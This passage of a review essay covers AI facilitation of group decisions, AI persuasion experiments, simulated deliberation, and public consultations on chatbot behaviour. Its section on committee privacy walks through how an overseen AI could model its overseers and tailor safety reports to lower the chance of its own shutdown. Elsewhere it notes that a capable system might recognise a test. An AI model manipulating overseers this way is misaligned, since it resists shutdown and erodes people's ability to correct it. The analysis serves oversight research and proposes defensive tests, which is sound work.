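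This makes the success of the private facilitators puzzling. Only 13 of their 46 groups had at least two members who had seen enough information to show that A had the most exceptional ratings, compared with 18 groups without a facilitator and 23 with the shared one. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people accept facts that went against their first preference, but they describe this evidence as exploratory. Another possibility is that Omar and Jill deferred to Maria, who had reason to favour A from the start. Such deference would fail whenever a committee's most persuasive member had misleading information.

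Participants also preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. Some people with private facilitators disliked that members got different messages. Rival companies would probably dislike it more, because none of them could see what the system had told the others.

It is uncertain how far these results would carry over to overseers of powerful AI. Everyone in a group earned the same bonus for the same right answer, so nobody gained by hiding a fact, as rival companies might. Many real decisions have no answer that anyone can check. The groups were strangers who met once. Córdova and colleagues did not compare the AI with a trained human facilitator or test the three interventions separately. They also cite an earlier experiment by Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues in which AI facilitation increased information sharing but did not reliably improve decisions.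 Participants assigned to facilitate there did about as well as the AI.

### Dividing money between charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied a decision with no right answer. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 879 participants help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three completed three rounds, each with a different set of three charities. In each round, members privately divided a budget, discussed it by text for five minutes and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations, which gave participants a reason to agree on a division, whatever it was.

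The first of two studies, with 204 participants, compared three AI models as facilitators, each given the same brief instructions. The second, with 675 participants, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. The problem-spotting facilitator looked for signs of trouble, such as one person dominating or everybody agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions to address it.

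The main outcome was the change in a consensus score based on a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the shares members give to the same charity. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine shares, regardless of charity. Parisi and colleagues rescaled alpha so that perfect agreement scores 100 and agreement no better than chance scores 25. If two members want a split of 50/30/20 and the third wants 40/40/20, the score is 89.

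The score depends on more than how far apart the members are. If two want 40/30/30 and the third wants 30/40/30, one person again moves ten points from one charity to another, but the score is only 33. The score is lower because it compares actual disagreement with expected disagreement, which is small when the shares are nearly equal. Parisi and colleagues also calculated simpler measures, such as the distance between members' allocations, and these too showed only small differences between facilitated and unaided groups.

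In the second study, the average score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. The differences were not statistically significant. There was little room for a facilitator to improve the results, since at least half of the unaided groups finished with a perfect score.

### How facilitators changed the allocations

The groups agreed no more closely, but some of them divided their money differently. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The larger shift is about a sixth of what the charity would get in an equal three-way split. Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering". It happened even though both facilitators were instructed not to introduce ideas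 of their own.

Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for these shifts, so they describe the findings as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, so about one should look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The result for the Global Fund for Women was much stronger than that threshold requires, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Still, researchers running a new experiment should predict the direction of a shift before measuring it.

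Judging from the transcripts, repetition seems to be part of the cause. When a facilitator restates one member's proposal, the proposal may become a reference point for the others or seem more legitimate. In a conversation from the first study, one member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans, while another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing. Gemini restated both positions. When the first member said that an even split between the animal charities would also be fine, Gemini proposed that split and invited anyone to argue for the orphans. All three members accepted this unusual proposal within about 90 seconds of its first appearance, though they all preferred animals and might have chosen it anyway.

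GPT-5 mini, another model in the first study, steered the discussion less subtly. It began one conversation by offering three ready-made splits, one labelled "urgent need", and a participant picked that one.

The second study randomized the order of facilitators, so its comparison is good evidence that they caused the shift. It does not show that they bypassed people's reasons, because a member who has to justify an allocation may honestly conclude that it was too generous. Parisi and colleagues did not ask participants whether they still accepted their allocations once they knew of the facilitator's influence.

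### Feeling included

Participants clearly preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many who preferred them wrote that the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive. But participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one. The number of messages varied about as much between members, and people sent slightly fewer of them, about 14 per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

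Participants' own ratings make the illusion look smaller. When asked whether they had felt heard, they gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind, so the evidence that they felt more included with a facilitator comes from written comments. Counting messages is also a crude measure of inclusion, because a member who writes once but whose point the facilitator brings back to the group may have more influence than one who writes five times and gets no response.

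Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators steered them. If so, trust would be a poor safeguard against steering. But their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and the closest evidence is that participants preferred the facilitated rounds. This supports a weaker warning, that people may like a facilitator and want to keep using it while it changes their decisions.

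### Why the results need not conflict

The AI facilitator made groups more unanimous in the hiring task but not in the charity task, probably because the charity groups had less hidden information for it to bring out and less disagreement for it to resolve. Members of the hiring groups had different information, and half of the unaided hiring groups ended up split. In the charity task, everyone could read the same descriptions, and most unaided groups agreed closely. The incentives also differed, since hiring groups earned their bonus for being right and charity groups gained influence by agreeing.

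Steering would have been hard to detect in the hiring experiment, because Córdova and colleagues could count any movement towards A as an improvement, whatever caused it. In the charity experiment, researchers could tell that allocations had changed, but not whether they had become better or worse.

A committee that oversees a powerful AI system would face both kinds of decision in one meeting. Whether the system can deceive its testers is a factual question, and the evidence may be spread among several engineers, as in the earlier example where two test results together justified a pause. How much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk is partly a question of values. A facilitator could help the committee answer the factual question, but its summaries could then shift the committee's decision about delay. As a precaution, the committee could use the facilitator while gathering facts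 and switch it off before deciding how much risk to take.

In both experiments, participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether the facilitator helped. The charity groups preferred having a facilitator, although it did not measurably improve their agreement or balance their participation. The hiring groups with a facilitator were right more often than unaided groups, but did not rate their discussions any higher. A company that chose a facilitator by surveying users could therefore pick one that doesn't help over one that does.

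### When the AI is trying to persuade

The facilitators in these experiments had instructions to stay neutral or to question whatever the group agreed on. ARCHES warns about manipulation, so it also matters how much an AI system could sway people if told to.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and researched them in advance.

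| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results.

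In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made them write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The 75-word limit in the hiring experiment may therefore have been a useful but partial protection, since an AI system that writes short messages at human speed can still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

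The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. This is a serious problem for a service that moderates disputes about facts, because a good moderator and a manipulator would both make many relevant factual claims, and users might not notice which of them was accurate. Overseers would need someone to check the claims independently.

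Five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence on people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about permanent changes in opinion, but less so for a committee that may have to vote on a launch the same afternoon.

These participants each talked to one persuader alone, but overseers on a committee would have the added defence that they could challenge its claims in front of one another. Expertise may also help, though the AI systems still beat the human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues include people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might try to persuade.

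### Do people's beliefs become more accurate?

Few experiments on AI dialogue measure whether people end up closer to the truth. They typically measure how far people move towards the AI's position, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) does. Its participants judged factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI response. In 21.0% of cases they switched to the AI's opposing position, and in 22.1% they did not change their belief. On the factual claims, they also held their beliefs more strongly afterwards. We can't tell whether they were better informed or just more confident without knowing how often the AI was right.

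Experiments in which people discuss conspiracy theories with an AI come closer to testing accuracy, because most of the theories are false. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a version in which participants explain a theory they believe and GPT-4 condenses it into one sentence. Participants rate their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100, discuss it with the AI, and then rate it again. If the theory is false, a lower second rating means a more accurate belief.

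But a system that made people doubt everything would also do well on that test. Researchers would need to include true claims that people wrongly reject and check that confidence in those goes up. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one trial in which AI dialogue reduced conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded people to adopt them. They also cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as their own internet searches did.

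All these trials involve one person and public information, whereas Direction 23 concerns groups whose members may each hold evidence the others lack. Researchers could use the hiring task to test for manipulation in such groups by secretly instructing the facilitator to favour the wrong candidate, then measuring how often the members noticed and how often they still chose the right one.

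## Models that predict how a committee will deliberate

Direction 22 calls for a system that can predict how a committee would deliberate in a meeting it hasn't held, using a model of interacting agents fitted to the committee's past behaviour. The obvious test is to withhold some of the committee's later decisions from the model and check whether it predicts them. The experiments on live discussion instead measured what happens when an AI system joins a meeting.

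Researchers have since built systems that do parts of this. The reward model in DeepMind's mediator predicts how one person will rank a text. Other systems predict a panel's verdict, how someone's opinion will change during a discussion, or the course of a whole meeting. The evidence is weakest for predicting whole meetings, which is what Direction 22 is about.

### Choosing a model of the members

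The classic models of group opinion treat discussion as a kind of averaging. In Morris DeGroot's model, each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the others' opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also pulls each member back towards their first opinion. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, members ignore opinions too far from their own. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that opinions in all three models can never leave the range in which they started.

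This would make them poor models of a safety committee. They could not predict the earlier case in which two overseers at 80% pooled independent tests and reached 94%. If the committee's rule were to pause at 90%, an averaging model would wrongly predict a launch.

Groups of language-model agents are the newer way to predict how a committee will deliberate. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* found that, with some model families, the agents' opinions move outside the range of their initial opinions. This could happen because the agents combine evidence well or because the underlying model is biased toward a particular answer. Only a comparison with real groups could show whether such agents behave like a committee.

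### A jury that never meets

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) predicts the verdicts of panels in content moderation. People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and a conventional classifier learns only the majority's answer. The *Jury Learning* system lets its operator choose the makeup of a jury, for example one in which half the members belong to a group that the comment insults. It picks real annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with other matching annotators and reports the median result.

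Gordon and colleagues tested their model on human ratings it had not seen, and it predicted individual annotators' ratings better than a conventional classifier did. When moderators chose their own juries, 14% of classifications changed. Who is on the jury can therefore matter a good deal, even when a model predicts all the votes.

However, the method doesn't simulate discussion among the jurors. If one juror knows that an innocent-looking word is a slur, her predicted vote may reflect this, but the other eleven votes stay the same. The method therefore suits a committee that votes without discussion, but not one whose members change their minds as they talk.

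### Predicting a change of mind

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, modelled how one person's opinion changes in response to arguments. A language model splits each message the person receives into separate arguments and marks each as for or against a proposition. A second program, trained on people's ratings of arguments, gives each argument a strength *s* between 0 and 1. The argument then moves the person's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, where zero means undecided) up or down by

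ln(1 + *u* × *s*).

The number *u*, called uptake, represents how open the person is to new arguments. Another number, *a*, multiplies their starting position and so determines how firmly they hold it.

Suppose *a* is 1 and a committee member starts out mildly supporting a launch, with a log-odds of 0.5. She then hears two arguments against it, each with a strength of 0.8. If *u* is 0.5, each argument subtracts 0.34 from her log-odds, and she ends up slightly opposed at −0.17. If *u* is 0.1, each subtracts only 0.08, and she still supports the launch at 0.35.

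The Belief Engine is also designed to avoid counting the same argument twice. If two arguments on the same side have very similar wording, it counts only the stronger one. This could be a serious mistake in a safety committee. If two engineers ran separate tests and both reported that the system deceived its testers, they would use nearly the same words, and the engine would discard one report. It would also count a single test twice if two people described it differently enough.

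Yang and colleagues tested the engine on DEBATE, a collection of online discussions whose participants privately stated their opinions before and after. They chose *u* and *a* using some of the discussions, then predicted participants' final opinions in the rest. The table shows the typical error, with opinions scored from −1 (fully opposed) to 1 (fully in favour).

| Participants | Number | Error if we assume no change | Error of the Belief Engine |
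|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved in the direction of the arguments they received | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved in the opposite direction | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0 | 0.006 |

Across all participants, the engine's error was only about 5% smaller than if it had assumed that nobody would change their mind. The much larger improvement in the second row doesn't measure prediction, because Yang and colleagues sorted people into these groups by their final answers, which nobody could know in advance.

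The third row may matter most for overseers. Of the 942 people who moved either with or against the arguments, 42% moved against them. A model built on the assumption that people follow the better arguments would mispredict all of these people. They may have distrusted the speaker, noticed something the software missed, or changed their minds for unrelated reasons.

Of the systems that model discussion, this one has the clearest test on real people's unseen answers. But it predicts individual opinions, and a committee's decision also depends on its voting rule, its chair and who speaks first. Yang and colleagues caution that people in short online chats may be less willing to change their minds than members of a citizens' assembly, who arrive expecting to listen and compromise.

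### Simulating a whole meeting

The most direct way to predict a meeting is to give several AI agents the members' roles and let them talk. The transcript can look convincing even when the simulated group reaches a conclusion the real members would not. Yang and colleagues cite DEBATE, which found that simulated groups converge more than human ones do, and Flechtner's *DelibSim*, which found that AI groups matched the procedural quality of human discussion but not how it changed people's conclusions. A system that filled in a committee's instructions by simulating a longer meeting might therefore find agreement where the real members would have been deadlocked.

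The result can also depend heavily on the simulation's settings. In one test, Yang and colleagues had a simulated supporter of compulsory voting face 15 rounds of counter-arguments. With *u* at 0.2, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, finished at +0.81, still strongly in favour. With *u* at 1, it finished at −0.49, and agents running on two other models finished at −0.96 and −0.99. The choice of setting and model therefore largely determined the conclusion. Yang and colleagues argue that their engine at least makes such choices visible, whereas an ordinary prompt hides them.

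Central bank committees are a convenient test case because they meet regularly and publish their votes. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) used AI agents to simulate the July 2025 meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The real committee left rates unchanged, and two members dissented in favour of a cut. One meeting provides only one group decision to compare with a simulation, and this one was easy to predict because financial markets expected no change and both dissenters had already argued publicly for a cut. A simulation could predict every vote correctly from the members' speeches without modelling their discussion.

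Older meetings would provide more data, but a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes. A better test would use the committee's full transcripts, which the Federal Reserve releases about five years after each meeting. Researchers could record predictions of who would persuade whom before a transcript comes out. Those predictions would also have to be more accurate than a simple forecast based on each member's last speech.

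### Agents that deliberate for absent people

On Habermolt, the public platform run by Low and colleagues, AI agents take part in deliberations in their users' place, which goes beyond predicting what people would say. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user has set and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and may propose one of its own. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, as DeepMind's mediator does. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to reconsider it, so there is always a current winner even if no user is present.

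By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Low and colleagues found signs that the agents were replacing users' views with the typical views of a language model. They measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical text. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the specific topic. This comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with more stored information about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

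If five overseers sent agents to a committee meeting, they might get five versions of one model's opinion, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation. This would undermine the reason for having several members.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. An agent that takes part more often is more work to check, and correcting its memory does not change what it has already said in other deliberations.

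Low and colleagues had other language models judge how representative the group statements were, based on each agent's profile and opinion. They did not test the agents against decisions that users made for themselves. If an agent had misrepresented its user, the judgments would have been based on the same error. A proper check would be to have users rank the statements before seeing their agent's ranking, then compare the two.

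Low and colleagues also describe a standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with that person there. Jarrett and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models could approximate this when a group was looking for a consensus. The standard is too weak for overseers. If an engineer would have been outvoted anyway, her agent could omit her warning and still meet the standard, and the others would lose information they might need a month later.

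### Leike's simulated public

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, applied simulated deliberation to alignment. He distinguished aligning AI with one person's preferences from aligning it with a group's. A chatbot can adapt to each user's taste, but somebody has to decide what it should refuse and how it should behave by default. Leike wrote that companies were mostly making these decisions on their own, and that commercial incentives might determine them if nobody set up a better process.

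One such process already exists. A mini-public is a small group of randomly selected citizens who study a question, discuss it and decide. But a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and training an AI system may involve millions of small judgements about values. Leike therefore proposed recording some real deliberations and training a language model to simulate the rest, in four steps:

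1. Collect questions about values, such as controversial requests and borderline cases in a company's content policy. Questions of fact or mathematics do not belong here.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record them. AI assistants give them a neutral briefing, answer factual questions and may facilitate. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
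3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's description of themselves.
4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

Leike considered three ways to combine the conclusions. The simulated people could talk until they reach a compromise. They could vote, though ordinary voting tends to neglect minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast one vote on each of 100 questions, or ten votes on the question they care about most. Real voters might secretly trade votes under this system, but a simulation can prevent that.

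Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public to discuss whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to people for review and then into future training. Leike did not want the simulation to replace real mini-publics or democratic institutions, and thought people should always be involved in important decisions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further and argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions.

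For the proposal to work, a short autobiography has to contain enough information to predict how someone would judge a question they have never considered. The model has to imitate people changing their minds as they learn, which Leike called technically difficult, and the modest results of the Belief Engine suggest it still is. The model also has to avoid relying on stereotypes. The method of combining opinions has to be good, since Leike acknowledged that much of the outcome depends on it. Finally, people have to accept decisions that nobody made. Leike saw that this leaves no one to blame when a decision goes wrong, and that most people would have no direct part in the process.

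The measure he cared about most was whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one, and he wanted regular checks of this to continue after the system was in use. Direction 22 needs the same check, which is also the most expensive one because each comparison requires a real mini-public.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt at all four steps. Leike described DeepMind's 2022 consensus system as a first step in this direction, and later projects supply other parts. DEBATE contains recorded discussions, along with participants' private opinions before and after, and Jarrett and colleagues trained models to represent individuals. *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a related idea, was a response to OpenAI's call for proposals on steering AI democratically. Each voter writes a constitution for an AI system. A GPT model then takes two constitutions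 at a time, simulates a debate between them and merges them, until only one is left. In the author's early example, the model did little more than combine both sides' ideas into a longer list, which avoids the hard part of deliberation, deciding what to give up.

Leike suggested eventually replacing each simulated person with an AI system much smarter than the person but closely aligned with them. Aligning AI with society would then reduce to aligning one system with one person, which most alignment researchers already work on. The reduction is incomplete because somebody would still have to decide how to combine the systems' conclusions. A smarter version of a person may also want different things. Leike noted that people's values tend to change with education, and he had no solution for making simulated people wiser without changing their values.

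Another weakness of the ChatGPT example is that copies of a language model would judge complaints about a language model, perhaps the same one. The case goes to human reviewers only if the simulated public sides with the user. If the copies share the flaw that produced the bad answer, they will approve it, and nobody at the company will review the complaint. This is tolerable for an offensive joke, but it would be much worse if the complaint were that the system is dangerous.

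### Talking about the system behind its back

Direction 21, privacy for operating committees, deals with that situation. Critch and Krueger want a committee that oversees a powerful AI system to be able to discuss it without the system observing them, much as managers discuss an employee's performance in private. In their scenario, one member begins to suspect that the system is misaligned and should be shut down. Without privacy, the committee could miss this first warning. She may hesitate to speak up if the others might reject her proposal and the system might find out and make a later shutdown harder.

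ARCHES suggests several protections, starting with secure rooms and ordinary cybersecurity. Better tools for inspecting an AI system might show when it is deducing private information, so that its operators could restore an earlier version. Critch and Krueger also propose training the system to behave as if it had never seen the committee's private discussions, even if they leak. They adapt this from fairness research, which has methods for stopping an algorithm from using a person's race or sex. They warn that this training could hide leaks, because a system that never acts on leaked information gives no sign of having it. If the training later stopped working, the system could act on a large store of secrets.

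Critch and Krueger describe Direction 22 as "in some sense opposite in spirit" to this, and leave the conflict for others to resolve. A good enough prediction makes eavesdropping unnecessary. A system that has watched the members for a year and can forecast how they would discuss any proposal can also forecast how they would discuss shutting the system down. Meeting in private would not prevent this, because the system would be working from what it had already seen in public.

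Suppose a committee of five can shut the system down by majority vote. One member already wants to, and the system estimates that each of the other four has a 30% chance of joining her, independently of the rest. She needs two of them, so the chance of a shutdown is 35%. If the system can lower each member's chance to 20%, say by tailoring its next safety report to each member's worries, the chance of a shutdown falls to 18%. The system would have almost halved the chance of a shutdown by slightly changing four people's opinions, and they might remember the report only as helpful.

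If the system's developers train it to produce reports that the committee approves of, and it can accurately predict what the members will approve of, it will tend to produce reassuring reports, even if it has no goal of surviving.

It would be hard to enforce a rule that lets the system model the committee on routine matters but not in discussions about the system itself, because the same people attend both kinds of meeting. In the Belief Engine, for instance, openness to argument is a number attached to a person, not a topic, so a value learned from budget meetings could be used to predict a meeting about a shutdown. Limiting the model to how the committee accepts or rejects risks, as ARCHES suggests, would not help, because a system would need that same knowledge to predict or prevent its own shutdown.

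Operators could at least test whether the system uses such knowledge. They could give it forged minutes in which the committee plans a shutdown, give an identical copy of the system minutes about something harmless, and compare how the two behave. A difference would be a clear warning, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because a capable system might recognise the test.

### A separate mediator

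A committee could instead use one AI system for the work it oversees and a separate one, a mediator, to help it deliberate. The mediator would hold the members' private opinions and any model of how they interact, and the overseen system would receive only the final instructions. Ideally, a different developer would build the mediator, and the committee would run it on isolated computers and erase its records after each meeting. The overseen system would then have much less data for predicting the committee, and the mediator would have no obvious stake in whether the committee shuts the overseen system down.

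This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't restore full privacy. The overseen system still receives the committee's instructions, questions and reactions to its reports, and it could build its own model from those. The mediator's records would also be an attractive target, since they would collect every member's doubts about the system, which might otherwise have existed only in the members' heads.

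The mediator might also be less independent than it looks. Some Habermolt users ran their agents outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, yet those agents' opinions were as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents (similarity of 0.747 compared with 0.745). Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the similarity comes from language models in general rather than from one model. If so, a mediator from another company could share the overseen system's blind spots, including a tendency to rate the same unsafe plan as reasonable.

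Someone also has to oversee the mediator, which could sway the members as persuasively as the systems in the earlier experiments. If a third system watched the mediator, that system would need oversight too. The problem is more manageable if the mediator has far less power than the system under oversight. A mediator that can only write text to five people, and that nobody depends on between meetings, is easy to switch off, so the committee can be quick to distrust it.

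A committee might make the shutdown decision best without any AI help. Mediators are most useful when there are many possible texts or plans to choose from, and a shutdown vote has only two options. Members can discuss it in person, with paper copies of the test results. ARCHES also mentions giving every overseer the authority to order a shutdown alone. The worried member in the example above would then need no one's support, and a system that predicted the others' votes could not prevent a shutdown by influencing them. Critch and Krueger warn that people could abuse this power, especially once society depends on the system. One very nervous member might also shut the system down repeatedly.

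## Public consultation on how AI models should behave

Leike wanted to simulate citizens because gathering real ones is expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted members of the public about how their chatbots should behave, usually online and about a thousand at a time. These consultations are closer to what ARCHES asked for than discussions of prisons or charities are, because they were about AI. But the participants did not oversee the chatbots, and the developers decided what to do with their answers.

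### How Polis finds agreement

Many of these exercises used or adapted Polis, an online platform where large groups vote on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they do not reply to one another.

Polis then groups people who vote alike. It reduces each person's votes to two numbers, uses them to place that person on a map, and groups people who are close together into clusters. The clusters depend only on how people voted, not on their age or party.

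A statement does well if every cluster tends to accept it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, measured this with a score called group-aware consensus. They estimated the share of each cluster that would vote "agree" and multiplied the shares together. Suppose there are two clusters, one of 700 people and one of 300:

| Statement | Agree in larger cluster | Agree in smaller cluster | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
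|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 60% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has slightly more support overall, but Y gets the higher score because both clusters accept it.

The score protects a smaller cluster from principles it dislikes, but doesn't help it get a principle of its own, because a statement that only one cluster wants also scores low. Passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it does, so a technical warning that most people feel unable to judge would probably fail.

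### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, an AI model compares possible responses using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the chatbot learns to prefer the responses that model chooses.

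Huang and colleagues consulted 1,002 adults in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. They asked participants to propose rules for an AI chatbot and required them to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

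The researchers turned these statements into training principles in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or made no sense, which left 275.
2. They split the statements into separate ideas and kept those with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
3. They merged similar statements, so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had submitted it.
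4. They reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became the principle quoted above.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The voters formed two clusters, and a score of 0.723 requires at least 72% of each cluster to agree, so the larger cluster could not simply outvote the smaller one. But two clusters represent a whole country only crudely, and a minority too small to form its own cluster did not have this protection.

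About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Raters' judgements of harm differed slightly, but the paper labels those scores inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

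The public model's answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their views.

Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. Participants therefore could not find out whether their suggestions had made a difference.

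The public model was a research model, but according to *Democratic AI is Possible*, Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it deployed.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme

OpenAI began its own programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, in the spring of 2023. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Each experiment had to include at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the teams' reports and interviewed representatives of about half the teams.

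One of the ten projects was *Generative Social Choice*, the method for representing opinions in proportion. Another, by the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion (*OpenAI x DFT* gives the team's account). A chatbot kept asking participants why they preferred an answer until it reached a value that people with different politics might share. Moats and Ganguly doubt that such values are much use in practice. Republicans and Democrats may both believe that the wisdom of elders is important, but that belief gives a chatbot little guidance.

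The Case Law project collected judgements about specific situations rather than general principles. For instance, it asked participants to choose between possible answers to a user whose guest will not leave, then varied details such as how long the guest had stayed. This avoids some of the vagueness of general principles, but somebody still has to choose the cases and decide what to do when participants disagree.

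Moats and Ganguly mainly criticize OpenAI's call for proposals for deciding in advance much of what the public could say. The call asked for methods that would work online with large numbers of people, and gave a system based on Polis as an example. Most teams therefore asked participants for principles that a general-purpose model should follow, rather than problems or fears. One team, Recursive Public, resisted the emphasis on consensus and grouped related statements to show the range of opinion, as a starting point for further discussion.

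Moats and Ganguly held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata to see what a more open question might produce. The teachers tried using ChatGPT to write quizzes, and the researchers expected complaints about culturally inappropriate examples. These didn't bother the teachers, but one worried that if every school used the same chatbot, students across the country would learn to predict the questions. A single informal session is weak evidence about teachers, but it shows how organisers can miss a concern by choosing the question in advance.

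The results did not bind OpenAI, which described the programme as a pilot. Most teams Moats and Ganguly spoke to were happy with the experience, but many had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results. OpenAI appears to have invited some teams to collaborate with it afterwards. Moats and Ganguly could not find a clear account of how OpenAI planned to use what the teams had learned.

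### Collective alignment at OpenAI

OpenAI later used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. By February 2025 it had begun pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

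These participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec itself, because the model had been trained on human preferences and its rankings might have matched people's for that reason.

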